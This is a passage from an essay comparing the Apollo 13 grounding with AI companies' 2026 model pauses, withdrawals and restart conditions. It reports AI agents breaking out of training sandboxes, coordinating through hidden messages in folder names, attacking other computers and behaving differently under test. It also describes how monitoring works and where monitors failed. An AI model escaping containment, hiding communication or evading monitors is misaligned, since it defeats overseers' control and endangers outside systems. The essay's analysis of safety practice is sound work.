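GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale, although OpenAI had warned that it could at times evade human oversight. The company withheld a newer model that had done worse. This decision can be defended because withdrawing a model that customers already use interrupts their work, while withholding an upgrade takes nothing away from them.

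### Anthropic's hold on new releases

At the end of November, Anthropic announced a broader hold, which did not follow an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. These filters check users' requests and the model's outputs, and block material that could help with, for example, a cyberattack.

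OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved, whereas Anthropic was concerned about what people might do with a model that followed their instructions. Anthropic could therefore end its hold without changing the model, once the filters around it were good enough. Apollo offers little guidance on this kind of hold because NASA was not worried about astronauts deliberately misusing the spacecraft to cause harm.

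The hold covered general release of new models, so customers kept the ones they had. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model but continued smaller-scale research. It said it would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei chose narrow holds, having argued in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development as a whole was "both infeasible and undesirable".

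### Whether the US government asked for any of these holds

There is no public sign that the US government ordered or requested any of the holds described here. The clearest evidence is a White House official's statement to Axios about the August delay to Astra, which said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. That is, the company told the government about a decision it had already made.

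That does not rule out private pressure. Officials can tell a company what they want without issuing an order, and the company might prefer to present the hold as its own idea. But test results, an incident or the state of a company's safeguards can adequately explain each known hold without a government request.

### How a company withdraws a model

A developer can most easily withdraw a released model when it runs only on computers the developer controls. Customers send requests to those computers and get answers back, but they never hold a copy of the weights, so the developer can change the service for everyone without touching their devices.

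An AI developer can return to an earlier version of its model. Engineers load the old weights onto the servers and send requests to them instead of the new ones. This requires a saved version without the fault and enough computers to run it during the switch.

A company can disable some of a model's functions, such as access to a web browser or a code-running tool. The model can still answer questions, but it has fewer ways to act on its answers. The company can also block particular subjects or kinds of output.

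Finally, it can give only certain customers access, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions. This makes most sense when an ability is useful to some people and dangerous in the hands of others. It helps much less if the model misbehaves with everyone.

OpenAI used the first method in April 2025. On 25 April, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI reported on 2 May that staff had changed the instructions the model received with every conversation late on 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. On 28 April, they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

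OpenAI missed the problem before release because it had no specific test for flattery. Its usual tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI could return to the old version quickly and easily because it had been out of service for only days. NASA had no such option in 1970 because its older oxygen tanks had the same dangerous design.

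xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disabled a function in July 2025. On 8 July, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI stopped Grok from posting text replies there, leaving it able to produce images. Four days later, the company blamed an update to the software that fed material to Grok on X. For 16 hours, old code had made the chatbot likely to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. According to xAI, the fault was separate from the underlying language model.

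If that explanation is right, a narrow withdrawal was reasonable, because the fault was in the connection to X. But xAI restricted the replies before it published the explanation, and it launched its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July. A more cautious company might have delayed the launch until it could show that the new model was unaffected.

In both cases the developer had a quick remedy that left most of the service running. A model that was attacking other computers would be harder to deal with. The developer would need to block new requests, stop the model's active agents, and then find any programs or stolen passwords the agents had left elsewhere. OpenAI had this problem with its package server in July 2026.

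### What withdrawal costs users

The Apollo grounding made scientists wait longer for Moon rocks and astronauts for their flights, but it did not cut off a service that people relied on from day to day.

A business that has built software around one model and tested it on thousands of examples has to test everything again if it switches, because another model can give different answers to the same questions. Its service may be down while it does this. Some users also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. That replacement had nothing to do with safety, but it showed that users may resist losing a model even when the developer offers a newer one.

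How much users lose when a model is withdrawn depends partly on the next-best option. In a programming test that Newsroom America reported, GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. A company using Astra for that kind of programming could probably switch to Sol without losing much, but one using it for harder scientific work might lose more. The best technical substitute could also be the least safe, because closely related models are more likely to share a defect.

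Developers can prepare in advance to make a pause less disruptive. They can keep a well-tested older version ready to run and tell customers which functions might be disabled in an emergency. Customers can keep a second supplier. These precautions cost money, but without them a developer that finds a serious fault will be under much more pressure to leave the model running.

### Why nobody can ground open weights

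None of these methods works once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded the files can copy them and run the model on a computer the developer does not control. The developer and hosting companies such as Hugging Face can remove their download pages, but existing copies will keep working.

The model files do not include the developer's filters and monitoring, so these are absent unless the user installs something similar. Users can also retrain the model, including to remove its refusals of harmful requests. If the developer publishes a corrected version, cautious users may switch to it, but anyone who wants the fault can keep the old one.

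NASA knew where all its oxygen tanks were and could keep every one on the ground. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has copies, how many there are or what people have changed. In that case, the developer cannot follow the rule of stopping everything that shares a defect, however clear the defect is.

The only reliable time to hold back an open-weight model is therefore before publication. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that in July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open-weight model for the second time in four weeks, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Before OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025, its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattack, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve.

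That test addressed the right danger because it assumed users could remove the published safeguards. But it could only estimate what people would achieve with the methods available in 2025. If someone later finds a better way to retrain the model, OpenAI can warn people but cannot take the model back.

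## What must be repaired and proved before restarting

After the Apollo 13 accident, NASA had to make another oxygen tank fire very unlikely and give crews a better chance of getting home if they lost their oxygen for some other reason. The Review Board's nine recommendations covered both. OpenAI wrote its own restart conditions in August 2026 and had to tighten them within weeks.

### Taking the fire hazard out of the tank

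The Apollo 13 Review Board's first recommendation was to remove from contact with the oxygen all wiring and unsealed motors that could short-circuit, or find another way to rule out a catastrophic electrical fire. It also wanted NASA to use as little Teflon, aluminium and other combustible material around the oxygen as possible. Fitting switches that could open at 65 volts and forbidding staff to empty a tank by heating it would have been simpler, and would have dealt with the known sequence of events. The Board asked for more because those steps would have left the motors, wires and Teflon together in the oxygen.

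Engineers took the fans out of the tanks, along with the motors and wires where the fire had most probably started, but kept the heaters. According to NASA, they upgraded the thermostats and sheathed all the electrical wiring in stainless steel. They also replaced the aluminium oxygen-quantity probe with a steel one.

Removing the fans created a new problem. Oxygen in a tank can settle into layers of different density. The fans had mixed these layers, which prevented sudden drops in pressure and made the quantity gauge more accurate. The Board had left open whether future flights would need stirring. Without stirring, the gauge was less reliable when a tank was nearly empty. This was one reason for adding a third tank, since a crew with three tanks did not have to run any of them so low.

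The valves that fed oxygen to the fuel cells had not caused the accident, but the Board had found in them the same dangerous combination of Teflon and electrical wiring in high-pressure oxygen. The wiring also had no fuse. Engineers redesigned these valves to keep the wiring away from the oxygen. The Board recommended a similar search of all NASA spacecraft, rockets and ground equipment that held dense oxygen or other strong oxidisers.

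The Board's second recommendation was to requalify the modified system, which means formally testing the new design before anyone relies on it. Repeating the old tests would have proved little, because the original tank had passed them without its switches having to open under load. The Board also asked for "careful attention to potential operational problems", and a tank that will not empty is an obvious example.

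### Surviving the loss of another tank

Apollo 13's two oxygen tanks sat on the same shelf, and the failure of one disabled the other. NASA added a third tank in a bay on the opposite side of the service module. A valve could cut this tank off from the other two and the fuel cells, saving its oxygen for the crew to breathe.

NASA also added an emergency battery to the service module, of the type that powered the lunar module's lower half, and stored about five gallons (19 litres) of drinking water in the command module. On Apollo 13, the fuel cells had supplied the spacecraft with both power and water, and they stopped working when the service module's oxygen ran out. The crew then had to rely on the lunar module, which was designed to support two men on the Moon for two days, to support three men for about four. By the Board's figures, when the crew cast it off, it had enough oxygen left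 for another 124 hours, but only enough power for about four and a half hours and water for five and a half.

These additions would have helped a crew whatever had destroyed the oxygen supply, including causes that nobody on the Board had thought of, but they would not have made a fire less likely. NASA needed both the additions and the new wiring because the Board could not say exactly where the fire had begun, and because a spacecraft can also lose its oxygen without a fire, for example through a leak, which the new wiring did not protect against.

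### Warnings and procedures

The alarm for rising pressure in oxygen tank no. 2 did not sound because an earlier warning about low hydrogen pressure was still active. That warning was nearly a false alarm, since it was set to trigger only 1 psi below the pressure at which the heaters were supposed to switch on, and small variations set it off several times during the flight. The Board recommended a wider gap and a system in which one alarm could not block another.

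The Board also found a fault in the indicators for the valves that supplied the fuel cells. An indicator showed "closed" only if both the hydrogen and the oxygen valves were shut, and the explosion had shut only the oxygen valves. If the crew had known, they could have reopened the valves before the fuel cells failed. The fuel cells would still have stopped once the remaining oxygen ran out, but the crew and Mission Control would have had fewer problems at once. The Board asked for a separate indicator for each valve, and NASA changed the warning systems on the spacecraft and on the ground to make faults easier to see.

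The Board also recommended that when a significant new fault appeared in a critical part shortly before launch, managers meeting to discuss it should review every previous fault in that part, including those already corrected or explained. An expert on the part would have to participate fully in the decision. When the tank would not empty in March 1970, nobody told the project officials that its shelf had been dropped in 1968, and the staff who changed the emptying procedure did not know the inside of the tank in detail.

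The Board's conditions also covered a fault unrelated to the oxygen tank. About 97 hours into the flight, Haise heard a thump from the lower half of the lunar module, and the current from its batteries jumped from under 3 amperes each to more than 30. The fault cleared by itself, but the Board considered it potentially serious and asked Houston to look into it.

NASA had a response ready two weeks after the Board reported. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 13 Mission Review* (1970), the record of the hearing on 30 June, lists NASA's charts on the first six recommendations, together with drawings of the redesigned oxygen system. The main hardware changes compare as follows:

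| Weakness | NASA's change | Purpose | How NASA could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Motors and exposed wires in the oxygen** | Fans removed; wiring sheathed in steel | Repair of the cause | On the ground, then in flight |
| **Switches not rated for 65 volts** | Better thermostats | Repair of the cause | On the ground, at full voltage |
| **Combustible parts** | Steel quantity probe instead of aluminium | Repair of the cause | On the ground |
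| **Both tanks on one shelf** | Third tank in another bay, with its own valve | Protection against any similar loss | Valve and supply in flight; survival of an explosion only by analysis and ground tests |
| **Little spare power or water** | Emergency battery and drinking water | Protection against any similar loss | On the ground; no later Apollo crew needed them |
| **Alarms that hid or missed faults** | Modified warnings on board and in Mission Control | Protection against any similar loss | With simulated faults |

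### How the changes performed on Apollo 14

Apollo 14 returned on 9 February 1971 after Shepard and Mitchell landed on the Moon. Its three oxygen tanks supplied the spacecraft for the whole nine-day flight. This gave engineers useful evidence about how the tanks worked without fans, which they could not fully test on Earth, where gravity helps to mix the fluid in a heated tank. The crew also ran a planned test of the system at a high flow rate, since later missions would need extra oxygen for spacewalks on the way home.

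Apollo 14, the next flight, had trouble with other equipment. The command module needed six attempts to dock with the lunar module after leaving Earth orbit. Before the landing, a faulty switch sent false abort signals, and engineers had to devise a change to the computer's program for the crew to type in. The landing radar then failed to lock on to the surface until the crew reset it. None of these faults involved the oxygen system. Repairing what had failed on Apollo 13 could not rule out new problems on the next flight.

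The flight was also weak evidence about rare failures. Apollo 13's tank design had also worked on earlier missions, and it failed only after somebody used it differently. The main reason for confidence in the new tanks was that they no longer had fan motors in the oxygen. There was even less evidence about the emergency battery and water, because a flight without an emergency cannot show how well emergency supplies work.

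NASA had been more cautious after the Apollo 1 fire, when it flew three Apollo missions without crews before putting astronauts aboard Apollo 7. By Apollo 13, command and service modules had already carried several crews, and after the accident NASA first tested the redesigned system in space on a full lunar mission.

### What OpenAI required before restarting

OpenAI described three kinds of safeguard in August 2026. Security measures limit what a model can reach, monitoring detects misbehaviour so staff can respond, and alignment makes the model less likely to misbehave. Alignment is the closest equivalent to taking the fans out of the tank, because it addresses the tendency that drove the July attack. Security measures and monitoring are more like the third tank and the new alarms, because they limit the damage if the model still misbehaves.

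The first condition was stronger isolation. OpenAI began to require separate virtual machines for code written by its models, with independent limits on network access around them, so that breaking through one barrier would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. NASA applied the same principle when it put the third oxygen tank in another bay. This protection depends on the barriers not sharing a weakness.

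The second was wider monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on the training runs and internal uses it thought riskiest, which did not include the July tests. It extended monitoring to all RL and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. First, detectors that need little compute inspect a model's internal activity for every fragment of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

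OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitored, so a group of agents running on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more to watch them. The figure varied widely between jobs. Unlike the redesign of an oxygen tank, monitoring uses resources for as long as the agents run, and a company under pressure to train faster could be tempted to cut it.

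The third condition was more evidence of alignment. OpenAI was building training tasks that reward a model for asking for clarification or stopping when a task is broken or impossible. Other tasks were meant to teach it to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within its permissions even when it comes across somebody's password. These tasks match the causes the company had identified.

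Outsiders can't easily tell whether this condition was met, whereas an inspector in 1970 could see whether a tank still had fans. OpenAI planned to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training, with three levels of response: stop at once, correct the model during the run, or correct it before the next one. Its plan gave no figures for these thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the largest RL run had restarted on 28 August and that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it didn't give a pass mark.

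### Two restarts that came too early

OpenAI had already restarted once after an incomplete repair. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken over the package server, staff removed the password all the agents shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests agents could send to it. They resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

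The new message board showed how narrow the repair had been. Agents had previously left messages in files, and now they wrote them into folder names, which still worked under the new restrictions. Rebuilding the server had erased the old board, but only as a side effect.

The staff had closed the route that agents had used, but the agents still had impossible tasks, a reason to look for help and a shared server to search for flaws. This was like replacing Apollo 13's thermostats and leaving bare wires in the oxygen tank. Checking that the old route was closed could not show whether agents would try to get out another way. Before restarting, OpenAI could have tested this by giving a few agents the same unsolved tasks under close watch.

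The second failure came after much more work. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, a research model reached the internet during a task that was supposed to be offline. Reuters reported that the model had used a configuration error and gained only limited access. The failure shows that the August improvements had not made OpenAI's training environments secure enough. In August the company had described controls designed to withstand the failure of any one of them, but in at least one place a single gap was enough to let a model reach the internet. This does not prove that restarting the largest run was a mistake, because OpenAI has not said that the failure happened in that run.

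The September incident was less serious than the July one, and some of the new safeguards may have helped. Public accounts are not detailed enough to tell how much of the difference was due to the safeguards and how much to what the model happened to be trying to do.

### Training without the internet

Before it resumed training on 1 October, OpenAI made a bigger change by ending frontier models' live internet access during training, as KSL also reported. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes this as "building an offline world", with several layers of isolation around it.

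Training a model offline resembles NASA's removal of the oxygen tank fans more closely than anything OpenAI did in August. An environment with no internet connection has far fewer ways to fail than one with a filter, which can allow the wrong connections. But NASA never had to put the fans back, whereas OpenAI's customers want models that can use the internet. A model trained offline will eventually have to work online, and its good behaviour offline may not carry over.

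The company then had teams of its own AI agents try to break out. They found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. According to Reuters, OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they had not released a new version. Operators can therefore remain exposed to a flaw that someone else has already fixed.

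This exercise was better evidence for restarting than a list of new controls, because capable agents had tried to defeat the controls. The flaws they found show that the test was demanding, but they may have missed others, and a later model may be better at finding them.

In a separate review of how OpenAI monitored agents inside the company, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

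By November, OpenAI had added a system that automatically halts the work if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. Once someone gives the order to stop, research jobs should stop producing output within 35 seconds. The July attack developed over days, and the delay was mostly in noticing it, so a quick stop is useful only if the monitors catch the problem.

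In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI also proposed a more formal standard that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a "safety case", before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, which its authors can defend, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments.

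A safety case would have helped in July because whoever wrote it would have had to explain why closing one route was enough. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. Even a rough safety case would give reviewers specific claims to dispute.

### How many clean trials are enough

Any such argument would include test results. Suppose staff many times give a model a task in which it could break into another computer, and never see it try. They can then calculate how high the true rate of break-ins could still be.

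If a model has a chance *p* of misbehaving in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. At any higher rate, the model would have misbehaved at least once in *n* trials more than 95 per cent of the time. When *n* is large, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the "rule of three".

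| Trials with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| **1** | 95% |
| **4** | 53% |
| **300** | About 1 in 100 |
| **3,000** | About 1 in 1,000 |
| **30,000** | About 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows use the exact formula because the shortcut does not work for such small numbers. They also show why NASA could not have relied on counting flights. After Apollo 14, a single successful flight was statistically compatible with almost any failure rate. Even the four Moon missions from Apollo 14 to Apollo 17 could not, by themselves, have ruled out a failure rate of one in two. NASA had to base its case on understanding the tank and testing its parts.

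An AI company can run far more trials than NASA could fly missions. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. Staff cannot make a small change to the model and discard the failed trial, because the changed model is a different one and the count should start again.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough depends on how many agents the company will run. With 20,000 agents, that rate would produce two failures on average and an 86 per cent chance of at least one. For a 95 per cent chance of no failures, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 390,000. Showing that the rate is that low would take roughly 1.2 million trials without a failure.

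Readers cannot do this calculation from the published results for Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra never went after the tempting targets in the test based on the Hugging Face incident, but it did not give the number of trials in that announcement. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "never" rules out a rate of 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

### When the trials mislead

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Running the same 100 tasks 300 times each gives 30,000 trials, but all of them will be clean if the model misbehaves only on a kind of task that is not among the 100. Agents that can communicate also break the assumption. In July, one agent's request for help changed what hundreds of others did, so failures came in a large group.

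It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI measured a more than hundredfold drop in misbehavior when it added its product safeguards, which shows how much the test setting can matter. Suppose staff saw no misbehavior in 30,000 trials with such safeguards on and concluded that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Without them, the same model might misbehave more than once in 100 trials. The Apollo switches likewise failed at 65 volts, a condition their tests had not covered.

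Unlike a thermostatic switch, a model can also recognise that it is being tested, and it might behave better when it suspects a test.

Suppose a model recognised 96 per cent of 30,000 tests and behaved well in those only because it recognised them. Only the other 1,200 would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The upper limit would then be 3/1,200, or 1 in 400, which is 25 times higher than the 1 in 10,000 that the full number of trials seems to support. At that rate, getting 30,000 unrecognised trials would take 750,000 tests.

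Real cases are less clear-cut than this example. A model may consider that it is being tested and still act as it would anywhere else. It may also suspect a test during real work, which makes the two settings less different than they seem. The opposite error is also possible, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The tests it seems not to recognise may therefore include some that it did, and as a group they may be unusual in other ways.

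A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that they were being tested and kept going because they were trying to satisfy a scorer. A model that believes everything around it is simulated may also take risks that it would avoid in the real world, so test results can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Testers need to vary how obvious the test is and see whether the model's behaviour changes, because more trials of the same kind will not reveal which is happening.

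This problem affects tests of the barriers less. If an agent told to escape reaches the internet, the barrier has failed, whatever the agent believed about its situation. If the agent doesn't escape, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent might have lacked the skill or might not have tried its best. Engineers can reduce that doubt by planting a known flaw and checking whether the agents find and report it.

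Even good tests miss some faults that appear only in real use. IT Brief UK quotes OpenAI, describing an earlier pause in the internal use of one of its models, as saying that tests before deployment are essential but that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss". OpenAI started with limited access, paused when problems appeared, used the failures to build better tests and then restored limited access. It also loosened the first version of its new controls after they caused unnecessary interruptions.

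Restarting in stages makes sense for AI because a company can run ten agents before it runs 10,000, while NASA could not send part of a crew to the Moon. The first stage should have the same tools and difficult tasks as the full run, or the company will repeat the mistake of testing a switch at the wrong voltage. Even then, a small first stage will miss some failures that appear only in large groups. If one agent in 5,000 starts a message board, a trial with 100 agents has about a 2 per cent chance of including such an agent, so staff would need to keep watching for it each time they added agents.

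## How long a pause lasts and what sets its length

NASA took 59 days to establish why Apollo 13's oxygen tank had failed and another 230 days to fly a crew again. The AI pauses of 2026 were far shorter, but comparing the number of days directly is misleading because AI models also follow one another far more quickly than Apollo missions did.

### Where the 289 days went

*A Slower Pace*, a NASA history of the launch preparations for Apollo 12 to 14, has dates that divide the time after the report into three stretches:

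| Period | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| **17 April – 15 June 1970** | 59 | Investigation |
| **15 June – 17 September** | 94 | Designing and making the new parts, while crews tested the unmodified spacecraft |
| **17 September – 9 November** | 53 | Fitting the changes and assembling the spacecraft and rocket |
| **9 November – 31 January 1971** | 83 | Final preparations at the launch pad |

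The division is rough, because engineers began the redesign before the Board reported. NASA had also already designed the largest new part, a third oxygen tank, for Apollo 16 and later missions, so it could modify that tank and use it earlier.

Apollo 14 had five planned launch dates, and the first two changes had nothing to do with Apollo 13's oxygen tank. NASA first moved the launch from February 1970 to July, probably because the success of Apollo 11 had removed the need to hurry. The next move, to October, fits a decision NASA made under pressure from budget cuts to cancel Apollo 20 and space the remaining missions six months apart. *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a NASA chronology, dates that decision to January 1970.

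After the accident, NASA postponed the Apollo 14 launch to 3 December 1970. In early July it postponed the launch another 59 days, to 31 January 1971, to allow time for changes to the spacecraft.

The three to four months of delay after October make up between a third and two-fifths of the 289 days. Even this share may overstate the effect of the accident. On 15 April, while Apollo 13 was still on its way home, a technician punctured a unit in Apollo 14's command module and spilled coolant over the equipment below. Cleaning up took about a month. This didn't delay the launch, which was already postponed indefinitely, but it might have done so on the old schedule.

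### What the delay cost NASA

Rocco Petrone, who directed the Apollo programme, estimated that the changes would cost $10 million to $15 million, under 2 per cent of the programme's budget for the year. His superior, Dale Myers, told the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences that flying later would save about $20 million. The saving would therefore have roughly offset the cost.

The House had also cut NASA's request for research and development by $106.1 million, and its appropriations committee had recommended holding Apollo 14 until 1971. NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, justified the January date by the time needed to build and test the modifications, and there is no good reason to doubt his explanation. But if NASA had wanted to fly in October, it would have had to argue with Congress, which funded it.

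Myers's saving was much smaller than the cut because NASA had to keep its specialists while they waited. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel also warned that "untimely delays" could erode the launch teams' skill and introduce risks that nobody had assessed. A longer grounding is therefore not necessarily safer, even for a spacecraft.

Because the schedule had stretched, NASA decided to recheck the valves that fed the lunar module's engines. This was a clear benefit of the extra time, since the work meant taking the craft out of its test chamber and separating its two halves, which would have been hard to fit in during a rush towards an October launch.

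### Apollo 13 beside other groundings

Four other groundings give some idea of what is normal after a serious failure:

| Grounding | Deaths | Length | What governed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apollo 1, January 1967** | 3 | 623 days to the next crewed Apollo launch | Rebuilt command module with less flammable materials; uncrewed test flights |
| **Apollo 13, April 1970** | None | 289 days | Review Board's findings; redesigned oxygen system |
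| **Space shuttle *Challenger*, January 1986** | 7 | 975 days | Presidential commission's findings; redesigned booster joints |
| **Space shuttle *Columbia*, February 2003** | 7 | 906 days | Accident board's conditions; changes to the fuel tank's foam; inspection in orbit |
| **Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019** | 346, in two crashes | 616 days in the United States | Regulator's approval of new flight-control software and pilot training |

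Apollo 13 led to the shortest pause in the table, less than half the length of any other. It was also the only accident without deaths, but the table gives little evidence that deaths determine how long a pause lasts. The 737 MAX crashes killed far more people than the other accidents combined, yet led to the second-shortest grounding. Apollo 13's pause was probably short because investigators soon traced the failure to one subsystem, which engineers could change without rebuilding the spacecraft around it.

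The pause after Apollo 13 looks even shorter relative to how often the vehicle normally flew. Apollo 14 launched 295 days after Apollo 13, about twice the 148 days between Apollo 12 and 13. The shuttle flew nine times in 1985, or about once every 41 days, and the gap between *Challenger*'s last launch and the next shuttle launch was 24 times that long. The shuttle flew five times in 2002, and the gap after *Columbia*'s last launch was nearly 13 times that year's average interval.

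A long grounding can still leave the problem unsolved. On the first flight after the *Columbia* accident, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off the fuel tank again. It missed the shuttle, but NASA did not launch again for almost a year. Engineers had spent two and a half years on the problem and still did not fully understand where the foam would come off.

### The lesson drawn from Apollo 1

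*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay written before the incidents of summer 2026, uses the longer halt after the Apollo 1 fire as a model for AI companies. It argues that Apollo 11 would not have succeeded without NASA's twenty months of investigation and redesign, and that the Soviet Union kept going after its failures and never landed a person on the Moon. The essay concludes that an AI company that stops to do its safety work properly could gain an advantage over its competitors, because customers and governments would trust it with uses they would deny to others.

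The first half of this argument is persuasive. The fire exposed hazards in the command module that could have killed a crew later, and NASA still met its 1969 deadline. But the halt delayed the program less than its length suggests. Uncrewed flights continued, and the lunar module was running late for unrelated reasons, so NASA could not have landed anyone in 1968 even without the fire.

The comparison with the Soviet Union is weaker. After Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of Soyuz 1 in April 1967, the Soviet Union flew no crew for 18 months, almost as long as NASA's halt. NASA still reached the Moon, so a long pause doesn't rule out winning a race. But because both sides paused, the comparison can't show that the pause was why NASA won.

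### Adjusting the AI pauses for pace

OpenAI paused RL on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, and its September pause ended 11 days after the incident. Apollo 13's grounding was about 20 times as long as the summer pause and 26 times as long as the September one. These multiples don't adjust for how much more often AI companies release models than NASA launched Apollo missions.

OpenAI's releases allow a rough comparison of the actual interval with the planned one. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, 28 to 58 days later. It withheld that model and released the next Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so the interval was 1.3 to 2.7 times as long as planned. The interval between Apollo 13 and Apollo 14 was 1.6 times as long as planned, at 295 days instead of six months.

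So the two delays were similar relative to the plan, but the training pause may have had little to do with OpenAI's delay, since GPT-6.1 Astra's test results held the model back. There was hardly a gap if we also count the smaller models OpenAI released that autumn.

The length of a pause can also be scaled directly:

1. Apollo 14 slipped by 92 to 122 days from its October date, which is 50 to 67 per cent of the planned six-month interval.
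2. The same share of OpenAI's planned interval of 28 to 58 days is about 14 to 39 days.
3. The same share of the 75 days that actually passed is 38 to 50 days.

By the first yardstick, OpenAI's two-week pause barely reaches the bottom of the range and its 11-day pause falls slightly short. By the second, both are much too short. The answer depends on what counts as the equivalent of a Moon mission. An update from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1 is probably too small to count, and a longer interval between major models would make the pauses look even shorter.

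A more basic objection to this arithmetic is that it measures how much a company gave up, which matters for judging its sincerity, but not whether the company paused for long enough. Releasing a model every two months does not help engineers understand a fault any faster. If they need 60 days to find out why agents attack other people's computers, a two-week pause is too short, however often the company releases models.

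### Anthropic's six-week delay

The longest AI pause with a stated length did not follow an incident. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted the delay mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

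Amodei added that the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible worry that one had occurred. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it.

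The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, made a much smaller estimate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) put the median effect of the six-week delay on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Such a median comes from running a forecasting model many times with different assumptions, and half of the runs give a smaller effect.

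The central assumption is that Anthropic's research and development continues while pretraining is paused. Staff can still run smaller experiments and improve their methods, with help from existing AI models. When the large run starts in January, it benefits from what they have learned since November, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay.

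A second restriction is Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI comes to automate AI research, Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 14-day wait thus causes a longer delay than a six-week one because it recurs with every new model, and each delayed model would have helped to build the next.

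Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, comes later, so the effect has more time to build up. Gould and Bostock explained that the delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one on hold.

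These forecasts come from one model and concern events with no precedent, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Their direction is more believable, because pausing one activity causes little delay if the people and computers involved can move to another that serves the same end.

The two- to three-day figure is compatible with Amodei's "very substantial", because Anthropic could lose six weeks to a competitor on its next model while the date at which anyone builds a dangerous system barely moves. A better test of the six weeks is whether the weights are harder to steal in January and whether the new model behaves better, since postponing that date was not the main purpose of the delay. Similarly, NASA did not ground Apollo to put off later Moon landings, and nobody would judge the grounding by how long it delayed them. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out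 that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

### What AI companies pay for a pause

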